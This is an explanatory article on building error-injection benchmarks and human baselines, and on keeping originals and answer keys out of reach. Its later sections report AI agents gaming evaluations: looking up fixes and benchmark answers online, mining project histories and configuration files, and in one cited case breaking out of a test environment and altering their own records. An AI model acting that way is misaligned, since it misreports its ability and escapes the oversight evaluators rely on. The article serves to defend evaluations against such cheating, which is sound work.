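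Peters and Ceci injected no errors, so they couldn't measure whether recognition helps reviewers find them. But their referees found fault with articles that the same journals had accepted. Tests of human reviewers therefore need the unchanged original as a control, just as tests of models do.

### Recognising the authors

Experiments on hiding authors' names suggest that reviewers know more about a manuscript's origins than the 8% implies. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), removing the names from manuscripts sent to a medical journal kept the authors' identity from 73% of reviewers. In *Peer review* (1997), Richard Smith, then editor of the medical journal *BMJ*, reported that blinding worked in only about half to two thirds of cases in three larger studies.

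In one of the studies in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), reviewers who couldn't identify the authors had fewer years of reviewing experience, had published fewer articles and spent less time on research than those who could. Age and academic rank made no clear difference.

Most of these manuscripts were new, so the reviewers must have relied on other clues, perhaps the topic, the methods or the references. A reviewer who recognises whose trial it is may not know how many patients it enrolled, but if the original is published, they can find the number with a short search. The experienced specialists whom a benchmark builder would most like to recruit are also the most likely to recognise whose work they are reading.

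### Three experiments with inserted errors

Medical journals injected errors into manuscripts long before anyone tested language models this way. The three main experiments used originals with very different histories.

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues reported that *Annals of Emergency Medicine* had sent its reviewers an invented manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The manuscript needed no disguise because there was no original for reviewers to remember or look up. KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, gives the number of reviewers as 203. Other sources give 262, which probably includes people who never sent a review. On average, reviewers found about a third of the major errors.

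In another 1998 study, Godlee, Gale and Martyn used a real paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet published. With its authors' permission, they introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the weaknesses. Smith reports that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. The reviewers couldn't have read the published version, though a few might have heard the work presented at a conference.

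Two of the five groups of reviewers in this experiment received the paper without its authors' names. They did not differ significantly from the other groups in the number of weaknesses they found, but they were less likely to recommend rejection. Disguising a paper can therefore change the verdict without significantly changing how many errors reviewers detect, which is another reason to score whether a reviewer locates the inserted error.

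The largest of the three experiments is the only one in which reviewers could have known a published original. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, used three published reports of randomised trials about ways of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and altered any reference to where the studies took place, then inserted nine major and five minor errors into each report.

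A later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, gives the detection rates. The 607 *BMJ* reviewers who took part found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first report, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, puts the number of reviewers per report at between 418 and 522. It also describes the originals as accepted for publication, but they had already appeared in print.

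| Experiment | Original | Disguise | Errors inserted | Found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | None, because the manuscript was invented | None needed | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | Accepted but unpublished | Names removed for two of five groups | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | Three published trials | Names removed, titles and locations changed | 9 major, 5 minor in each | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors (29%, 30% and 33%) |

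Reviewers did no better on manuscripts based on published papers than on the invented one. If many of them had compared the text with the original, their scores on those manuscripts should have been much higher. This is weak evidence, because the errors, journals and reviewers all differed, but it suggests that a disguised published paper can still give a usable baseline.

Schroter and colleagues report that some reviewers discovered through bibliographic searches that the manuscripts came from published articles. Some of these reviewers assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had deliberately inserted errors and looked harder for them. Finding the original can therefore make a reviewer either less or more likely to notice a change, and memorisation can have either effect on a language model. Schroter and colleagues didn't think this and the other possible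 distortions were large enough to invalidate their conclusions, but they don't say how many reviewers found the originals.

That was more than twenty years ago. Anyone can now paste a sentence into a search engine, which can lead to the original even if the title and location have been changed, as long as the other sentences are intact. The risk that human reviewers will look up the original is now probably greater than the risk that they will remember it.

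### Why these figures are not a ready-made human baseline

A model's score is not directly comparable with the 25–33% from the *BMJ* experiments. Those reviewers were writing ordinary reports for an editor, whereas a benchmark usually tells the model that the artefact contains an error and asks where it is. Schroter and colleagues raise the possibility that reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper, which would make the counts lower than what they could have found. Injecting a single change into each artefact and asking for its location avoids this problem.

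The results fit that explanation, although they don't prove it. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. This flaw alone can be reason enough to reject a trial, and over 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with under 40% of the others.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, objected more broadly in a letter to Times Higher Education that artificial studies of peer review strip the process of its social context and tend to confirm what their designers already believed. This is a strong objection to using such experiments to judge journals, but it matters less for a benchmark meant only to measure error-finding, as long as nobody presents the baseline as the performance of peer review.

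Training also changes the human baseline. In the second report, reviewers given a self-teaching package found 3.14 major errors on average and those who attended a training day found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third report, about six months later, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. A model given a detailed prompt about which kinds of error to look for should be compared with reviewers given the same guidance.

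Reviewers who drop out can also distort the result. In the first report, reviewers who then stopped found an average of 2.11 major errors, while those who continued found 2.67. If the builder pays reviewers to review a long series of papers and reports results only for those who finish, the baseline will probably be too high.

### Proofreading a familiar text

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the task, in which people look for errors in a text they already know. The effect of knowing the text seems to depend on who wrote it.

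Levy (1983), in *Proofreading Familiar Text*, found that people checking someone else's writing detected errors better in a passage they had already read than in a new one. A plausible explanation is that they needed less effort to follow the meaning and had more attention left for the words on the page.

By contrast, Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, found that people were worse at detecting errors in a text they had written themselves than in someone else's. Writers can read what they meant to write instead of what is on the page.

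These experiments concern errors in wording, but an injected change in a paper usually leaves a sentence that reads well. A reader with more attention to spare for spelling won't necessarily notice that a trial has the wrong number of patients. The results therefore indicate, at best, the direction of the effect. They give some reason to think that having already read somebody else's paper will help a reviewer more often than it hurts.

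The result for people's own writing also helps in choosing reviewers. A paper's authors know the work better than anyone, so they can confirm that the original was correct and that the altered claim is false. But they are a poor choice for judging how hard the change is to find, because they may read past it, or remember the original number and spot the change instantly. The person who injected the change is a poor judge of this for the same reasons.

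### Choosing reviewers and asking what they knew

The best baseline reviewers know the field but not the paper. Seniority is a poor way to find them. KevinMD summarises a 2007 study of 2,856 reviews for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, in which neither experience, academic rank nor formal training in statistics or epidemiology reliably predicted good reviews. In another study in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, quality fell between the ages of 30 and 50, while training in epidemiology or statistics raised it slightly. (The conclusion of that abstract credits older reviewers with better reviews, which contradicts its own results.)

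The two studies have conflicting results on training, so a short practice test is a safer way to select reviewers than qualifications or job title. According to both studies, a benchmark builder can recruit younger researchers without much loss of quality. Younger researchers have usually had less time to read the literature, so they are less likely to know the original.

A workable procedure would be:

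1. Exclude the original's authors, their close collaborators, anyone known to have refereed the paper and anyone who has cited it. The builder can check collaborators and citations from public records, without telling the reviewer which paper is involved.
2. Test the remaining candidates on a few practice items from other papers, and choose those who do well.
3. Tell every reviewer which sources they may use. For example, they may consult textbooks and look up statistical methods, but may not search for the manuscript's title, its sentences or the study it describes.
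4. Collect the answer and lock it before asking about recognition. A question beforehand suggests that there is an original to find.
5. Ask whether the reviewer had read the paper, heard a talk about it or seen its results elsewhere. Then ask for the title or an author, whether the reviewer searched for it, and whether the recognition came before or after finding the error.
6. Report the results for everyone, for those who recognised the original and for those who didn't, with the number of people in each group.

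Asking reviewers the same questions about a few unpublished manuscripts helps estimate false recognition. Reviewers can confuse one paper with another on the same subject, so some will claim to recognise a manuscript they can't have seen. If 5% do so for unpublished work and 13% claim to recognise published work, part of the 13% is probably false recognition. Asking for a title or an author identifies many of these cases.

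The builder shouldn't simply discard everyone who recognised the original. Suppose that none of 100 reviewers knows a paper and 30 find the change by checking. Ten of the 30 then search for the published version to confirm their answer. If the builder removes those ten, 20 of the remaining 90 reviewers are correct, and the baseline falls from 30% to 22%. Those ten found the error before they saw the original, which is why the procedure asks reviewers which they found first.

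Each item needs two expert validators. One should see only the altered version and explain how a reader could tell that the marked passage is wrong. The other should see both versions and confirm that the original passage was right and that the change makes it wrong. If the first expert recognises the paper, the builder should give the item to someone else, because the expert might explain the error from memory ("the published figure is 412"), which a reader of new work couldn't do.

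### Making the comparison with a model fair

The model has often been trained on an original that the human reviewers haven't read. In the earlier worked example, a model finds 30% of the changes by reasoning but scores 37% because it has memorised some of the originals. If reviewers who haven't read the originals also find 30%, the model appears to be seven percentage points better than people, though the two would do equally well on a new manuscript.

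Letting the reviewers read the originals first wouldn't make their comparison with models fair, because a person who read a paper yesterday remembers different details than a model trained on it among billions of other documents. The reviewers' score would also no longer measure how well people find errors in new work, which is the purpose of the baseline.

The fairest comparison uses originals that are new to both the model and the reviewers, such as unpublished work, or papers that appeared after the model's release and that the reviewers haven't read. FLAWS comes close to this for models because it uses recent conference papers, but human experts may well have read them. If the benchmark's builder has only public originals, the main comparison should include only those that the model does not appear to have memorised.

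The model and the human reviewers also need the same conditions. If the model may return ten passages, reviewers should be allowed ten too. If an agent can search the web, reviewers should also be able to, although when the original is public, the test then partly measures who finds the published version first. Time is harder to equalise, since a model can read a paper in seconds, while Schroter and colleagues gave their reviewers three weeks. The benchmark's builder can at least report how long the reviewers spent and how many attempts the model had.

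Reviewers who have read neither the originals that the model knows nor the unpublished ones can also help to separate the effect of memory from a difference in difficulty, as these invented figures show:

| | Known to the model | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% | 30% |
| Reviewers, if both sets are equally hard | 30% | 30% |
| Reviewers, if the known set is easier | 44% | 30% |

If the reviewers find 30% of the errors in each set, difficulty doesn't explain the model's 14-point advantage, and memory is the likely cause. If they show the same advantage, there is no sign that memory helped the model. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models, which won't hold for every kind of error. For example, a model may easily check a long calculation that would tire a person, so the builder should compare the results for each type of change.

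The main obstacle is the number of human reviews needed. Detecting a 14-point difference of this kind with 80% power takes about 350 independent results in each of the four groups, which requires 700 human reviews, more than three times as many as Godlee and her colleagues collected. A smaller study can detect a large difference in difficulty but can't rule out a small one.

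## Keeping the original and the answers out of reach

The benchmark's builder has to control what the model being tested can reach during the test, both in the files it receives and on the internet. Afterwards, the builder has to decide what to publish, because anything put online may end up in the training data of later models.

### Traces in the files

The files that come with an artefact often identify the original or contain a copy of it. Many of these traces also help an honest reviewer, so removing them makes the task less realistic.

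| Trace | How it leads to the original | What to do | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, authors, registration number | A search for any of them finds the published paper | Replace the title and remove the rest | Small if reviews are anonymous anyway, but nobody can check a trial against its registered plan |
| References | Authors cite their own earlier work, and an unusual list can identify a paper | Mask the authors' citations of themselves | The reviewer can't check claims about the masked papers |
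| Repository history | Earlier versions contain the correct line | Delete or rebuild the history | Programmers use it to learn why a line exists |
| Installed packages and build files | They may include the unaltered program | Delete them and build again from the altered code | Small |
| File dates | The file that the builder edited is newer than the rest | Give every file the same date | Almost none |

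Copies of the original are easy to overlook in a software project. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a study that trained AI agents by rewarding correct solutions, models recovered missing code from build files and from a second source folder. The researchers then deleted both, along with installed copies of the project.

An installed copy can also lead an agent to suspect that a solution exists. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the code-editor company Cursor, Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019. The agent used the copy of the program already on the test machine, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and began looking for the fix.

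The software that runs the test can leak answers too. *Avalon-M1* (2026), another study of training by reward, lists 60 test environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, usually in feedback, tool results or error messages. Evaluators at CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, discovered that agents had found the answer to a hacking challenge in a configuration file.

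### Why an injected change needs a different clean-up

If a project's developers made an error and later fixed it, the project's later history contains the answer. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the eight models tested scored higher after this later history was deleted from the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bugs in several programming languages. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. If the deletion had made no difference, the chance that none of the eight would score higher is 1 in 256, ignoring ties.

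Not every model takes advantage of a project's history. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a model scored slightly lower when its developers let it use the commands that show this history. They attribute this to its training, in which they had blocked attempts to use them.

When a benchmark builder injects an error, the project's earlier history still contains the correct line, so deleting only the later versions would leave the answer in place. *SWE-Time* (2026) keeps a project's history up to a chosen date so that agents can investigate a bug as a developer would have at the time. This suits natural bugs, but keeping the earlier history would reveal the answers in a benchmark with injected errors.

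*Avalon-M1* describes a similar leak in SWE-smith, a collection of programs with injected bugs. The bug was an uncommitted edit to the project, so the standard command for listing recent edits showed it, and another command restored the original code.

The simplest remedy is to delete the history and save the altered program as the only version. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) uses this method for real security flaws. It points out that a human developer with the same bug would consult the history, so deleting it removes a normal way of working. A builder who wants to keep the history could rewrite it so that the line is in its altered form from the version that introduced it. That takes more work, because later edits to the line have to stay consistent with the alteration.

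### Looking up the answer during the test

Removing traces from the files is not enough if the examinee can search the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) ran three search agents from Perplexity on three public sets of questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark, including its answers, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. In some cases an agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

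On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, one agent's accuracy was 20% higher on questions it had found a copy of. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If the 15% drop is in percentage points, the effect on a whole benchmark is about half a point.

The rerun was also more sensitive than comparing questions within a single run. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, agents did no better on questions they had found a copy of than on the others, but one agent did worse on those same questions when it could no longer reach the copies. A builder who wants to measure the effect of lookup should therefore run the same items with and without access.

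Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found far more leakage on medical questions, which exam-preparation websites and forums often repeat. For almost a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, an older benchmark, the agent opened a page that gave the answer. They estimate that leaked material raised scores by up to 4%.

They treat finding the source article without the answer as a milder leak. On MedMCQA, the agent got 97.5% of questions right when a page contained the answer, but only 61.7% when the page had just the question or its specific context. Harder questions may explain part of this gap, since the agent may search longer when stuck. In a benchmark built by injecting changes into an article, however, finding the original is as good as finding the answer.

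Coding agents can often find the fix for a real bug on the project's public website. Jain used a language model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful ones as cases where the agent had looked up the fix. Jain then deleted the project history and blocked the agent's access to most of the internet.

| Benchmark and model | Open access | Restricted access | Fall in points |
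|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer, Cursor's own model, had the largest fall, so the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But the restrictions also blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation, which may explain some of the loss.

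Blocking access lowers a model's score by much less than the share of answers it had looked up, because the model could have solved many of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.8 looked up the answers to 63% of the tasks it solved, or about 55 of its 87 percentage points, but it lost only 14 points under the restrictions. Roughly a quarter of the looked-up solutions therefore seem to have depended on access. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar proportion. A leading model had copied the published solution in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked, so access was decisive for the other third.

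These proportions may not carry over to injected changes, where the original gives the whole answer to a reviewer who has missed the error.

### No access, blocked sites or logged access

Cutting off the internet gives the strongest protection. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent's machine can reach only the server that runs the model, and Cuadron and Gupta seal each BOBA-Bench project into an offline copy. The drawback is that agents can't install missing software or read online documentation. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) notes that some bug reports contain links that an offline agent can't open, but accepts this because it considers leakage the greater risk. CAISI had left internet access on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the packages they needed. Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by supplying the packages in advance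 or, when the original work is a paper, the text of the works it cites.

Blocking particular sites leaves more of the normal work intact, but the builder has to think of every site that holds the original. A paper may be on the journal's website, a preprint server, the authors' own pages and several sites that copy papers automatically. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only modestly, and suggest that other sites also held leaked answers. A filter that hides pages published after the benchmark's release does not help with injected changes, because the original was published before the benchmark.

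Even a list of permitted sites can give agents access to the original. Jain let agents download packages from a few approved collections, but such a collection can contain the original if the altered program is itself a published package. *Avalon-M1* uses narrower rules, which can permit a single address on a site and become stricter before the agent starts work. Its researchers had already removed project histories from one set of tasks, but in 24 of 66 audited sessions, the agent still fetched the project or its fix from GitHub.

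Logged access is the most realistic option, because the agent works as it normally would and the builder examines the record afterwards. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI used a language model to search its old logs in late 2025. Agents had succeeded by looking up the answer in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. People confirmed each case, but the search may have missed others. Wang and colleagues compared their own detector with human judgements on one medical benchmark, and it caught 83.3% of the leaked answers with no false alarms.

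An agent can leave a suspicious entry in a log without having found the answer. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 read later versions of a project without opening the fix it needed. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* counts a successful run as a failure if its log contains a command for viewing history. This rule is simple and strict, but it penalises agents that would have succeeded anyway. Repeating the item without access to the history gives a fairer result.

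The rates vary too much for a builder to borrow one from another study. They range from 0.1% in CAISI's logs to more than half of Jain's runs. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs with the network open, and downloaded the task's own project in 25 of them. The models, tasks and tools differed across these studies. Instructions also matter, since Jain saw more lookup attempts after telling the model to keep working without stopping.

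Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato argue in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) that each evaluator has to certify each run, because a benchmark's publishers can't know what access later evaluators will allow. They don't count an instruction not to look up answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the model obeys. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, agents broke out of a test environment and altered their own records, so evaluators also need monitoring that the agent can't reach.

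### What to publish and what to keep

A benchmark with injected changes has three parts that the builder can publish or keep private: the original, the altered version and the answer key.

| Kept private | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Copying the answers directly | Comparing the altered version with a public original reveals them |
| Altered version and answer key | Learning the changes from the release | A model can remember or look up the public original |
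| Original and answer key | Finding the changes by comparison | A model trained on the altered text may come to accept the wrong number as normal |
| All three | All of these | Somebody who handles the files may leak them |

Angulo and colleagues make the same distinction for benchmarks in general. Their example is a private set of genetics questions based on published case reports. A model can answer from the reports without having seen the questions.

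Injecting new errors into a public original changes the answers, but a model may still remember the original. Suppose a builder changed the number of patients in a trial report from 412 to 214 for last year's benchmark, and this year restores the 412 and changes the dose instead. Knowing last year's answer no longer helps a model, but one that remembers the original report can still notice the wrong dose.

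Publishing the first version may even have made this more likely, because an altered copy contains almost all of the original text. In the earlier worked example, reasoning finds 30% of the changes, the model knows half the originals, and memory alone would reveal 20% of the changes in those. Its score is 37%. If the release leads later models to know all the originals equally well, the score on a fresh set of changes will be

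0.30 + 0.70 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The score rises by seven points although the model reasons no better than before.

Xi and colleagues published the whole FLAWS dataset and their code, so other researchers can check the errors and apply the method to newer papers. But models trained after the release may have learned which passage is wrong in each of the 713 items, so their scores on those items are no longer good evidence that they can find errors.

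### Ways to guard the files

A *marker string* (or canary) is a unique sequence of characters that the builder puts in every file so that developers can recognise the file and leave it out of their training data. It works only if developers look for the string and everyone who copies the file leaves the string in. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA where other people had removed it.

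A marker is still worth adding, because a model that can recite it has probably trained on a file that contained it. The builder should remove it from the text shown to the model being tested, because it would identify the benchmark. The marker protects only the altered copies, since the published originals don't contain it.

Encryption keeps automatic collectors from gathering readable text. The builder has to give the password to everyone who runs the test and trust them not to post the decrypted files. If the password is on the same page as the file, encryption protects only against collectors that don't use it to decrypt the file. Han and colleagues warn that more capable agents may get past simple encryption, but didn't measure how often this happens.

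Restricted access requires people to register or apply before they can download the files, but one careless or dishonest user can defeat it. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access on Hugging Face, yet the agents found answers in unrestricted copies that other users had uploaded. Han and colleagues asked for several copies to be removed, which helps only after someone has noticed them. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, suggests sharing benchmark solutions only on request or making them harder to collect automatically.

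When an evaluator tests a model through a company's interface, every altered artefact goes to that company's servers, even if nobody can download the benchmark. The evaluator can withhold the answer key, but if the original is public, the company could find the injected errors by comparing the two versions. The evaluator has to trust the company not to keep the items or train on them, and can rarely verify this. A contract that forbids storage gives the evaluator a legal remedy but no way to check compliance. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running the model on private hardware.

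Search tools can cause a similar leak, because an agent may type parts of the artefact into a search engine. Han and colleagues point out that benchmark material can then spread further if somebody publishes the search logs.

Splitting a benchmark into public and private halves lets the builder test for leaks. If the items are divided at random, a model that has learned the published answers will do better on the public half. Readers have to trust the builder to split the items fairly and to keep the private half private. The test also needs many items. If FLAWS were split into halves of about 356 items and a model scored about 39% on each, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be about 7 points. Equal scores would therefore rule out only a large effect from the released answers. They also wouldn't show whether the model remembered the originals, because if all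 the originals are public, remembering them raises both scores equally.

Replacing questions on a schedule limits how long a leak can affect scores. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an experiment in which researchers tested models without search tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to test web research. MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5% of the tasks from memory, which shows why fixed questions lose their value. The same researchers built LiveBrowseComp, which keeps adding questions about recent events.

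When replacing a set of injected changes, the builder has to use new originals as well as new changes. Each new set may be easier or harder than the last, so scores from different dates aren't directly comparable. The builder can keep some private items for two rounds and use them to estimate the difference in difficulty, but those items have more time to leak. Readers have to trust the builder to maintain the same standard for every set.

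### SWE-bench Pro and its three parts

SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended and then stopped recommending, uses several of these methods. Its bugs are natural rather than injected, and its three parts differ in what they keep private.

| Part | Problems | Originals | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 from 11 projects | Public | Public |
| Held-out | 858 from 12 projects | Public | Private |
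| Commercial | 276 from 18 projects | Private code of start-up companies | Private |

The held-out part keeps the wording of the tasks and the choice of bugs private, but a model may have learned the projects and their fixes in training. Only the commercial part also keeps the originals private. However, outsiders then have to trust the builder and the start-ups, because they can't see the code or the tasks.

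*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public problems at launch, while the best models solved fewer than 20% of the commercial ones. Familiarity with public code could explain the gap, but the difference has a margin of error of five to six points, and commercial code may also be harder to repair. The builders released no launch scores for the held-out part.

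Scores on the public part have since risen close to the maximum. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks and released the resulting 642 as V2 in October 2026. With lookup blocked, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems, 87.2%. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

Better models and repaired tasks must explain much of the increase, but memorisation could explain some of it, because the fixes are public and blocking the network doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Running the same systems on the commercial part under the same restrictions would show whether their success extends to code they can't have seen. V2's scores can't show this because V2 revises only the public part. The commercial tasks would first need the same inspection, because broken tasks could lower the systems'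 scores.

### What privacy costs

The repair of SWE-bench Pro shows how much work such an inspection takes. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks that automatic audits had flagged. Because the tasks are public, people outside the team could look for faults too, which they couldn't have done with private tasks. Dan and colleagues describe a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, that started from public reports and outside audits and corrected 102 tasks.

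FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, has the same weakness. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, keeps most of the problems private so that models can't train on them. In June 2026 Epoch released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Keeping problems private limits the number of people who can find a mistake, and until someone does, a model can lose credit for a correct answer. Privacy didn't cause the errors, though, and the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro needed repair even more often.

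Keeping a benchmark private also gives an advantage to anyone with special access. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a high FrontierMath score for its o3 model. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, but this became public only after the announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known. Critics objected that OpenAI could have used this access to improve its score.

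Epoch replied that it should have been more open about the arrangement. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that a held-out set OpenAI hadn't seen would allow an independent check. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. A held-out set is better protection than a verbal promise, because it can reveal an unfair advantage whether or not the company admits to one. It doesn't remove every advantage, though, because a company that has studied hundreds of problems knows what kind to prepare for, and its competitors may not.

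Private sets also tend to be small, since each item needs permission, expert checking and protection. The commercial part of SWE-bench Pro has 276 problems, but by the earlier calculation, a builder needs about 710 items in each set to detect a seven-point effect of memorisation.

Builders can reduce these drawbacks without publishing everything. Independent experts can inspect the private items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate they find. Builders can also give all developers the same access and state who funded the benchmark and who has seen which parts. Angulo and colleagues propose a standard form that accompanies each score and records the precautions taken, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. They had two people check 41 published documents for such information, and none of the documents covered all five kinds of contamination they distinguish. The two checkers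 often disagreed, so the exact reporting rates for each kind are uncertain.

A builder who replaces the items regularly can also publish each set, with its answers, once it is retired. Outsiders can then check whether the injected changes were real errors and whether the originals were correct. If they find many faults in a retired set, the current one probably has similar faults, because the same people made it in the same way.
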